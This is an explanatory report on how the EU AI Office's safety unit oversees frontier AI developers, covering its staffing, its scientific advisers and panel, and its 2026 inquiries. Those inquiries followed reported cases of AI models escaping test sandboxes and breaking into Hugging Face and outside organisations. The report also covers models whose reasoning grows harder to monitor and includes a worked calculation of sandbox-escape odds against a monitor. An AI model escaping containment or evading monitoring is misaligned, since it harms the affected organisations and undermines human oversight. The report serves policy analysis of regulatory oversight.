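Most large developers signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other providers to expect more requests for information. A3 will therefore probably have to do more work per model for Meta than for Google.

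Signatories still have a lot of freedom over what their reports contain. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card (a public safety report) for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it sometimes refused tasks during capability tests. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task if it had not refused.

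That kind of choice can greatly change a result. Suppose Heron attempts 100 dangerous tasks, completes 10, fails at 60 and refuses 30. Its success rate is 10% if refusals count as failures, 14% if the testers leave them out, and 40% if refusals count as successes. OpenAI took the cautious option of counting refusals as successes, which makes a model look more dangerous. Another company could count them as failures and report a much lower rate from the same transcripts. A3's staff have to spot this difference before they compare the two reports.

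In Martino Lena's second example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment, meaning its trained tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. This case is harder for A3 to deal with than the first because it can't determine by recalculation whether OpenAI's decision was acceptable.

She proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers have to make such judgment calls, and that providers report what they decided at each one. This would suit a small unit because staff could compare companies line by line instead of searching each report for buried assumptions, though they still wouldn't know whether the reported numbers were true. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has made a more ambitious proposal to put EU safety teams inside the developers.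 Placing two people at each of five companies would take a quarter of a 40-person unit.

### Incident reports and early conversations

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
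| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. If Heron's deletion of hospital records turned out to be irreversible, its provider would have two days to submit a first report, which might reach A3 before anyone understood why the deletion happened. A3's staff would have to decide quickly what else to ask for and whether other companies' models might do the same.

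A3 also talks to providers outside any formal case. The Office spent the year before August 2026 receiving information from them and holding technical compliance dialogues, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and officials have said these talks may now intensify. Virkkunen told Reuters that the regulators advise companies on how to evaluate their models and how long an assessment should take (Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026)). Such advice is most useful before release, when a company can still change its test plan easily. The Office has to rely on persuasion at that stage, because the Act doesn't require approval to launch a model.

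Designing evaluations is the part of the job closest to research. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The organisation chart on the European Commission's page about the Office shows A3 as a single box, with no teams by risk. The closest public indication of how A3 might divide the work comes from the Scientific Panel, which planned its own work with the Office in November 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists five areas for that work: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, CBRN risks, and loss of control.

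A3 may well divide its work in a similar way, though that is a guess. An even split of 40 people would put eight in each area, before subtracting managers and anyone working on a case. The real split is probably uneven, since Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity when she described the staff's backgrounds. Biology could easily have only a handful of people.

### The people in the unit

Matthieu Delescluse, a career digital-policy official, has led A3 since December 2025 as its first permanent head. Transformer named three of the unit's early technical hires in autumn 2025. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the unit's first staff member. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

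At least two people had already left the Office for the same British institute that year. Transformer didn't name them, so the three names indicate who was on the founding team but may not match the current staff.

Putting a policy official in charge of engineers makes some sense, because much of a head of unit's work is reviewing drafts, arguing for staff posts and getting files through the Commission's hierarchy. Someone who knows what each level will object to can save weeks on a case.

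The arrangement is weaker when the technical staff disagree. If one engineer wants to count Heron's refusals as successes and another wants to leave them out, Delescluse has to decide which engineer to trust or ask someone more expert. The natural person to ask is the lead scientific adviser, who works outside the unit, but Bertuzzi reported that this post was still empty when Delescluse was appointed.

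The long vacancy probably did more damage than the choice of candidate could. The unit that would have to apply the Code's safety chapter had no permanent head while independent experts drafted the Code and the Commission negotiated over it with the developers. Delescluse then had less than eight months before enforcement began.

### August: the first requests

The case that dominated the autumn began before the Commission had any powers. On 21 July, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

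An official said in Brussels on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official didn't rule out a formal follow-up. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, complaining that Europe had responded to the OpenAI incident with silence.

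The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect. Virkkunen described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models, and the buildings that house them, from theft by a person or an AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Office was already in close dialogue with them.

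Reports differ on how many companies had to answer these safety questions. Reuters wrote that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about safety and security, and later about transparency and copyright. Euractiv reported that the 30 or more companies received questions about copyright, and that a smaller group received the safety questions. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) says that the Commission confirmed requests to more than 30 firms on both subjects together.

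Euractiv's version is the most convincing because it rests on an interview from the same week and fits what Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October. Constantin reports that she said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one question was whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. There are far fewer than 30 such providers.

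Copyright files are largely a job for lawyers, who can check whether a company has published the required summary of its training data, but safety files need A3's staff. By keeping the number of safety files small, the Office did roughly what Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, had recommended to Soares in July, which was to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks.

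The Office sent the requests quickly, within 22 days, but it had spent a year talking to the same companies and could prepare its questions in advance. Assessing the answers takes longer. A security engineer could spend weeks checking a company's account of how it would stop an AI from stealing its own weights. On 9 October, 46 days after the first requests, Virkkunen was still assessing responses.

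If a company doesn't answer, Euractiv explains, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

### October: questions about escaped models

On a Politico podcast that Uuk summarised on 6 October, German MEP Axel Voss said the Commission was failing to keep up with AI and that its working methods didn't suit such fast-moving technology. He called enforcement of the AI Act "not on the level" he would like. Voss, who had called in 2024 for a much larger team, belongs to the same political group as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

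In an interview with Reuters three days later, Virkkunen said that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle and can deal with rogue AI systems, and she rejected technology companies' complaints that it was already out of date. She was defending the law, but Voss had complained about how the Commission was applying it. She came closer to addressing his point in Dublin on 14 October, when she said that the Office had begun enforcing the rules and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps".

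Inside IT reported on 12 October that, by then, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic and sent binding requests to several Chinese companies, as Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, and the Office made formal demands after judging those documents insufficient.

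To reach that judgment, someone had to understand the incidents well enough to know what was missing. Axios reported that the AI agents in the Hugging Face case had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Reviewing 20,000 logged actions at 30 seconds each would take one person about four working weeks. Software can filter out most of the routine entries, but an investigator has to know what to filter for, and has to repeat the work for Anthropic's three cases.

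The formal questions became public about 10 weeks after the Commission gained its powers and 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Some of that time went on first asking for documents to be provided voluntarily. The US Federal Trade Commission was no faster, sending demands for documents to both companies on 14 October, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such incidents. Voss's complaint so seems fairer about the summer's incidents than about the August requests, and even on those incidents the Office wasn't unusually slow for a public authority.

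### A legal dispute that needs engineers

The Act's exemption for testing before release may prevent the Commission from acting on the answers. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep likewise argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so the company apparently didn't rely on that reading.

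An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view, which Bot Mutiny quotes at length. The official said the Commission won't police testing itself, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Officials compare this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. To use this argument, A3 has to establish what the models did outside the test environment and whom in Europe they affected. Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, among others.

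Another argument is that OpenAI had duties to secure one of the models and report serious incidents, because that model was already on sale in Europe (Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face*). But it had worked alongside a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. A3 would have to work out which model did what, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the released model would never have escaped alone.

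The Commission could also examine how the companies had prepared for a break-in, rather than the break-in itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This looks like the safest basis for a case, because the duty to assess systemic risks extends to development. Much of the evidence would be in the frameworks and model reports that A3 already holds. Its staff would check whether the company had considered that a model might break out during a test, and whether its precautions were reasonable given what it knew.

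### November: a second round of questions

The Commission's questions would be relevant to more than one of these arguments. According to its account of the panel's November meeting, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices. Panel members contributed some of the questions after meeting Virkkunen on 9 October.

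Asking about every case could give A3 a lot to read. The public knew about a few incidents, but a company that constantly tests its models may have records of many smaller ones, and A3 would have to work out which mattered.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays an account from the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card for Astra had described this problem. The request suggests that someone at the Office is reading system cards closely and following the research. It also extended the inquiry from the summer's incidents to the design of the models.

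A3 probably also helped prepare briefings for three of the Act's advisory bodies while it was working on the two companies' cases. The AI Board, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, met in Brussels between 16 and 23 November. The Office briefed the Forum on enforcement and on recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Board also received a technology briefing, and the Panel heard about the first enforcement actions.

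### December: investigations in preparation

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, they could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. That was still the position on 6 December.

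If an investigation were opened, A3 would have to turn what it has learned into evidence, and the engineers doing that would have less time to read the next model report. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act. Its main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December. If the AI cases open in December 2026, the Office will also have taken about four months, although Christoph points out that the platform team had more staff and years of experience in competition cases. The Commission fined X two years later, in December 2025, so a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic could easily take until 2028.

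It is hard to tell how much of the pace comes from a lack of staff and how much from any reluctance among the commissioners to confront an American company. A larger A3 would get through the replies faster, but it wouldn't change the commissioners' willingness to act. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act in 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. The New York Times, which Uuk also summarises, reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners were undecided about whether to tighten AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical risks.

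### No known test of a model

Every enforcement step made public since August has involved documents and questions. The spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information, which implies that the Office hadn't used its power to test a model in either the OpenAI or the Anthropic case. No test of another provider's model is publicly known. The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November doesn't mention a consultation. This is only weak evidence that none took place, since the Office could consult the Board in writing or keep the subject confidential.

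Testing the model might not have been the best use of A3's time so far. To find out what happened at Hugging Face, investigators need logs, staff accounts and details of how OpenAI set up the test environment. Running the model again would show what it can do, which OpenAI doesn't dispute. Testing would be more useful for checking whether the fixes work. A3 could put a model in a copy of the repaired environment and see whether it still gets out.

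Some outsiders want the Office to start testing soon. In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests by using all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' reports of their computing use and test results, because the Act's strictest duties still depend on the companies' own declarations.

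## Who gives the Office scientific advice?

The Office gets scientific advice from its lead scientific adviser, a senior member of staff, and from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts who advise part-time. Neither was in place before June 2026. Once the AI safety unit (A3) begins testing models, its engineers can consult either one when they disagree about what a result means.

### The adviser's job

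The most detailed description of the post is in the European Commission's *Objava slobodnog radnog mjesta glavnog znanstvenog savjetnika* (2024), the Croatian text of the vacancy notice. The adviser leads the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and focuses on testing and evaluation, working closely with A3. This includes developing risk assessment methods, metrics, benchmarks and procedures for validating results. The adviser also helps set good practice for reducing risks, including cybersecurity standards, and gives opinions on particular frontier models. Because the Office also promotes AI, the job includes advice on innovation policy.

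The post is graded AD 13, on a scale for EU administrators that runs from 5 to 16, and the adviser reports to the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli. The adviser works alongside A3 but doesn't manage its staff. In a dispute like the one over Heron's refusals, the adviser can recommend a scoring rule and explain to Sioli why it is sound, but Delescluse, as head of the unit, gives the engineers their instructions.

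The Commission makes the decisions that bind providers, and the adviser has no vote or veto over them. The adviser's influence is indirect. A commissioner would take a risk by supporting a fine if the adviser thought the test behind it was worthless, because the provider's experts would probably find the same faults.

### Two years to fill the post

When the Office opened in June 2024, Agence Europe reported that its lead scientific adviser was unlikely to be named before the summer. The Commission looked among its own staff first, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. On 25 October, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* that the Commission had found no one suitable and decided to consider outsiders. He added that "internal political dynamics" had held up the post at first.

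Outsiders could apply from 15 November to 13 December, according to the European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They needed EU citizenship, 15 years of professional experience, a doctorate or equivalent, at least ten years in AI or a related field, and a strong publication record. The Commission favoured applicants who had worked on AI evaluation, safety or cybersecurity, or had helped to build large frontier systems. It offered a four-year contract, extendable by up to two years. The basic salary would be about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024).

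The Commission received "dozens of applications" but had not chosen anyone by May 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. She wrote that the Commission would prefer a European, and recalled Fiona Scott Morton, an American it chose as chief competition economist in 2023. Scott Morton withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. In fact, the published conditions for the AI post allowed only EU citizens to apply.

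The post was still empty in December 2025, when Bertuzzi reported Delescluse's appointment. Alessandro Abate's employer, the University of Oxford, later announced his appointment in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The announcement is undated, but it was online by mid-August 2026 and refers to the start of enforcement. Oxford gave no starting date or contract terms. Abate had joined the Scientific Panel as an Oxford researcher on 1 June, so the Commission probably appointed him as adviser between then and mid-August, around 20 months after applications closed.

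### What a verification specialist can judge

Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford and studies stochastic systems, whose behaviour is partly random. Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, whereas testing covers only a limited number of runs. For a stochastic system, the requirement is often a limit on a probability, such as a chance below 1% of reaching an unsafe state. Control means designing the rules or devices that keep the system within that limit.

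Suppose Heron is working as an agent inside a sandbox. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it tries to get out, and a monitor stops 95% of attempts. The chance of a successful escape at any one step is then 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, which sounds negligible. Over a task of 1,000 steps it becomes

1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The monitor would have to stop about 99% of attempts to get the figure below 1%. Someone with Abate's training would also ask whether the steps are independent. If Heron learns from each failed attempt, later attempts are more likely to succeed and 4.9% is too low.

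That kind of reasoning suits the Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern models that got out of test environments. It helps less with some other risks on A3's list. A proof needs a mathematical description of the system and an exact definition of failure, and nobody has a usable description of everything a large language model might do or an exact definition of harmful manipulation. Abate would have to rely on other people for advice on biological weapons. Oxford's announcement mentions only academic work, so he may also lack the experience of building frontier systems that the Commission listed as an advantage.

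### Did the Office need an outsider?

While the Commission was still searching internally for an adviser, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this was a mistake. They thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a qualified AI scientist. They were more worried about the Office's other hiring, arguing that the adviser would influence recruitment and that good scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a strong scientist at the top.

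They based this on a comparison with the British and American AI safety institutes. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers. The American one had recruited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety in about the same time. After more than 100 days, the EU AI Office had neither a scientific adviser nor a head of safety.

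Petropoulos and Reddel were right about internal candidates, as the Commission's failed search among its own staff soon confirmed. But opening the post to outsiders didn't bring a quick appointment, so the restriction can't have been the only obstacle. They had also mentioned pay, since a suitable person could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company. The adviser's salary is at the bottom of that range.

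The prediction about recruitment has proved less accurate. The three early technical hires that Transformer named all joined A3 while the adviser's post was vacant. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two rounds, in March and July 2024. These 27 are weaker evidence against the prediction, because many probably applied before anyone knew how long the vacancy would last.

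The Office had trouble hiring, but it is unknown whether the long vacancy for a lead scientist deterred applicants. A famous adviser could not have changed the low pay and slow procedures. The vacancy probably harmed the Office's judgment more than its recruitment, since it had no lead scientist to say which tests the Code of Practice should require. Hiring for the 40 or so contract posts planned for 2027 will show whether Abate's presence helps with recruitment, though his effect will be hard to separate from that of the Office's new powers.

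### Sixty experts

The Scientific Panel gives the Office access to a much wider range of specialists. Its members advise on which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them, and they can warn the Office about a particular model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows at most 60 members, and the European Commission filled every place.

Candidates could apply to join the scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Members serve for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms.

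Each candidate needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists them:

- evaluating what models can do and tend to do
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
- misuse, including chemical and biological weapons
- cyberattacks carried out with AI
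- the developers' own security
- risks that emerge from a model's behaviour, such as deception
- measuring the computing power used in training.

The Commission must also appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable candidates apply. These countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 people. The Commission's page about the panel lists 49 people from them. Every country except Liechtenstein has at least one member, and seven EU countries have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

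The cap of three per nationality could exclude a fourth German who is better qualified than the only candidate from a small country. But the Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to the rest of the world, including one with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian machine-learning pioneer. These places are valuable because the Office's July call for contract staff was open only to EU citizens. Counting those from Norway and Iceland, 13 of the 60 members are listed under nationalities that would have made them ineligible for those jobs.

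The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The University of Cambridge counts five current or former members of that centre on the panel, including Ó hÉigeartaigh. About a sixth of the 60 experts belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. Many of the experts therefore already know each other's work, which helps them get started but may also make them more reluctant to disagree.

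### How a formal alert works

The panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Office about a model. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.

Suppose Heron's provider has kept to its first estimate of training compute and never notified the Commission. A security researcher on the panel tries the public version and finds that it can break into company networks. She can prepare an alert without the Office's permission. She writes down the facts, her reasons and a contact point for the provider, and asks the other members to support the alert. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, including those who don't vote, so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes in favour.

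The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, and the Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has a complete answer. It must then close the alert or start using its powers to request information, test the model or demand measures. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, and the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the case. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate Heron as a model with systemic risk, and the stricter duties would then apply.

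The researcher might want to see Heron's internal test results before she accuses anyone. The panel can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider, but the rules make this difficult:

| What members want | Support needed in a panel of 60 | What the Office does |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing with outside parties | 3 members ask the chair | Helps to organise it, as part of the secretariat |
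| Documents from a provider | An appointed rapporteur, authorised by 20 members | Decides within two weeks and gives reasons for a refusal |
| A formal alert | 31 members | Decides within two weeks whether to act |

The Commission appoints a member as rapporteur to lead a particular task, usually with two contributors. A member working on her own initiative would apparently need that appointment before she could request documents. If the Office agreed to the request, only the rapporteur and the contributors could read what the provider sent, so most of the 31 members voting for an alert would have to trust their colleagues' account of the evidence.

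The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but has no similar rule for closing an alert. The panel could therefore spend weeks collecting 31 votes for an alert and receive only a very short answer. Ignoring such an alert would still be politically awkward, particularly if the model later caused harm.

### Working on an evaluation

If the Commission decides to test Heron, it can also appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, alongside any staff from A3. It must first consider whether the appointment would affect the independence of a task a member already has on the panel. If so, another member takes over that task.

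This protects the panel's advice but not necessarily the evaluation. If the researcher who found Heron's break-ins has already submitted her alert, she no longer has a current task to hand over, and the Commission could appoint her to test her own allegation. The separate rules on evaluators' independence give the Commission grounds to choose someone else, and it probably should, since the provider's lawyers would certainly question her independence.

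### Time and pay

Members should attend meetings regularly, read and comment on drafts, and put in the effort their tasks require, but neither the regulation nor the call sets a number of working days. Most members have full-time jobs at universities. If each gave the Office one day a month, the panel would supply 60 days of work a month, about as much as three full-time employees.

The Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the Office has requested. It also reimburses travel, as far as its budget allows. The regulation leaves the rate of pay to the Commission's general rules. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are therefore not paid for that work, although it is the task for which their independence from the Office matters most.

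Both the Office and the national authorities that supervise AI products can ask the panel for help, and the Office decides whether the panel has time for the authorities' requests. Each request it accepts takes up a rapporteur and two contributors, so twenty requests at once would occupy the whole panel. Far fewer would occupy all the specialists in a field such as biological weapons.

### The first six months

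The panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen on 9 October 2026. Members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still follow how models reason, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The meeting led the Office to put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

This was a good use of part-time experts, because they could draw on what they already knew and Office staff could turn their suggestions into legal requests. Uuk reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës also took part in the Advisory Forum's meeting on 16 November.

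The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. In the morning, the Office explained where it needed scientific input and invited members to propose topics. The members spent the afternoon working out the scope of their first projects, according to the European Commission. Nearly a quarter of their two-year term had passed by then. The Commission doesn't mention any formal alert in its account of the day.

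A few months' delay does little harm to slower work, such as designing a benchmark. It matters more when a developer releases a new model and A3 has to judge the safety report within weeks. A panel member may be busy teaching that month. The panel can improve A3's judgment, but consulting it also takes some of A3's time, because somebody at the Office has to find the right expert, check for conflicts of interest, arrange secure access to the documents and understand the answer.

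### Experts who know the developers

Panel members may not be employed by an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests from the past five years, including jobs, consultancy, advisory posts and research funding, as well as current investments and any relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. The Commission publishes the declarations but tries to keep them out of search results.

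An interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission can reject a candidate, keep a member out of certain meetings or drafting work, or require the member to abstain from a discussion or vote.

It will need to make such judgments often. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Jacob Hilton is a former OpenAI researcher. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a case like his, the developer's contract may be with the organisation rather than the expert, so the ban on contracts may not settle the matter.

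Advisers can also have interests opposed to the developers'. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the November letter urging the Commission to use all its enforcement powers. A provider facing a fine could use a connection like that to question an adviser's impartiality, as readily as the provider's critics could point to a former employee's loyalties.

A complete ban on experts with connections to AI developers would make the panel much less useful. Developers control access to unreleased models, so most people who have tested one have dealt with a developer. Former employees also know what records a company keeps, which helps the Office decide what to request. It seems better to let these people advise on methods but keep them out of decisions about companies they have worked for or with. The Commission would be more credible on this if it published who withdrew from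 which discussions.

Members' independence from the Office itself is less clear. The Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. The call for experts lists A3 as the unit responsible for applicants' data, which suggests that it also handled the selection. A3 therefore probably helped choose the experts whose alerts it has to assess, since a job notice for the unit lists responding to those alerts among its tasks (European Commission, 2025).

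Abate's position raises the same problem more directly. On 5 November 2026, at least two and a half months after Oxford announced his new job, the Commission's page on the panel still listed him as a member and did not mention the job. The page included the October meeting, so someone had updated it since the summer. He may hold both roles, or he may have left the panel without anyone correcting the list.

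The implementing regulation requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and doesn't expressly exclude Commission staff. But the AI Act bars panel members from taking instructions from anyone, and the lead scientific adviser reports to Sioli. If Abate has kept his seat, he could vote on an alert and then advise the Office on whether to act on it. The simplest solution would be for him to give up the seat. Italy would still have two members, and the Commission could replace him from its reserve list of qualified candidates.

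## How does the Office hire machine-learning and evaluation specialists?

The AI Office recruits its machine-learning engineers mainly as contract agents, on one-year contracts renewable up to a total of six years. Scientific Panel experts can keep their university jobs while they advise on a test, but the engineers who run the test usually have to join the EU's staff. EU staff law largely determines who may apply for these engineering jobs, how the Commission selects candidates and what the engineers earn.

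### Four kinds of contract

| Form | Main conditions | Longest stay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | EU citizenship, a degree and success in an open competition | Until retirement | The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) runs the competition, and departments choose from its list |
| Temporary agent | EU citizenship, a three-year degree and the experience the post needs | 5 years in the AI Office's 2025 notice | A Commission panel, which considers officials first |
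| Contract agent | EU citizenship, a three-year degree and a pass in EPSO's test for contract staff | 6 years | The unit with the vacancy, after an interview |
| Seconded national expert | Three years' experience and a public employer that keeps paying the salary | Normally 4 years, exceptionally 6 | The employer, the national government and the Commission |

Permanent posts are the hardest to get. About 170,000 people applied for 1,500 entry-level jobs in the EU institutions in 2026, or about 113 per job, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«المفوضية الأوروبية».. جهة مرموقة بحوافز مالية وضغوط عمل خاصة* (2026). That competition was for generalist administrators, so skill at designing a cyber test would have helped an applicant very little.

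A temporary agent works on the same pay scale as an official, but for a fixed period. When the European Commission (2025) advertised for a team leader in the Office's legal unit, A2, it gave priority to officials and to people who had already passed a competition, and could hire an outsider only if none of them was suitable. The first contract would last one to three years, with one possible extension of up to two years.

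Contract agents add capacity in fields where the Commission has too few officials. They have a separate, lower pay scale with four function groups, and specialists belong to the highest, function group IV. A July 2026 notice for a legal officer in A2 lists the standard conditions, which include a degree, a very good command of one EU language and a working knowledge of another (European Commission, 2026).

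Seconded national experts stay on the payroll of a public employer in their home country. The European Commission can make an exception for people from universities or independent research institutes, but not for engineers employed by AI companies. The Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* in the innovation unit, A4, required candidates to have spent at least a year with their current employer and to apply only through their country's representation to the EU.

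Officials, temporary agents and contract agents must normally be citizens of an EU country. Staff law allows the European Commission to authorise exceptions, which let it choose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton in 2023, but it has offered none in the AI Office's notices. The Commission decides for each national expert post which countries candidates can come from. The A4 post was open only to candidates from EU countries, but for a post in a unit working on accessibility the Commission also accepted candidates from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The standard form also has a space for adding countries outside Europe's single market.

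### One candidate and the 2026 call

Suppose Inês, a Portuguese engineer who has tested language models in Zurich for six years, wanted to join the AI safety unit (A3) in summer 2026. Her obvious route would have been the July call for about 40 contract staff, which included technology specialists as one of four profiles.

The European Commission divided that profile into ten kinds of specialist. Inês would fit best among the AI safety specialists, who work on model evaluations, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Security specialists would work on problems such as protecting model weights. The ten also included economists, forecasters, and people with knowledge of AI and expertise in one risk, such as chemical and biological weapons.

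The Commission required no particular degree or minimum experience for any of these specialists, whereas lawyers needed a law degree and at least two years of relevant work, and even paralegals needed two years. The specialists would still need a university degree of at least three years, recognised by an EU country, because the general rules for function group IV require one.

These conditions are looser than those of the first call, in 2024. Applicants then needed a master's degree in a relevant subject and a year's technical experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, and experience of model evaluation was only an advantage. The change makes sense because a master's degree is weak evidence that someone can build a good test, and by 2026 the Office knew much better which skills it lacked.

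By midday on 8 September, Inês had to register in EPSO's database and fill in the Office's own form. The Office keeps the forms and looks for the best matches each time a post opens, so she was not applying for a specific job. The Commission tells applicants that they are signing up for DG CONNECT's platforms directorate, apparently because it reused an older text.

If Inês is a good match, the Office may invite her to a multiple-choice test called EPSO CAST, an interview, or both. She must pass the test before the Commission can hire her. EU institutions use CAST for contract staff in many fields, so it can't replace a technical interview. Under the standard procedure, a panel interviews her in English and possibly a second EU language. She must then supply her diplomas and pass a medical check. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to the post.

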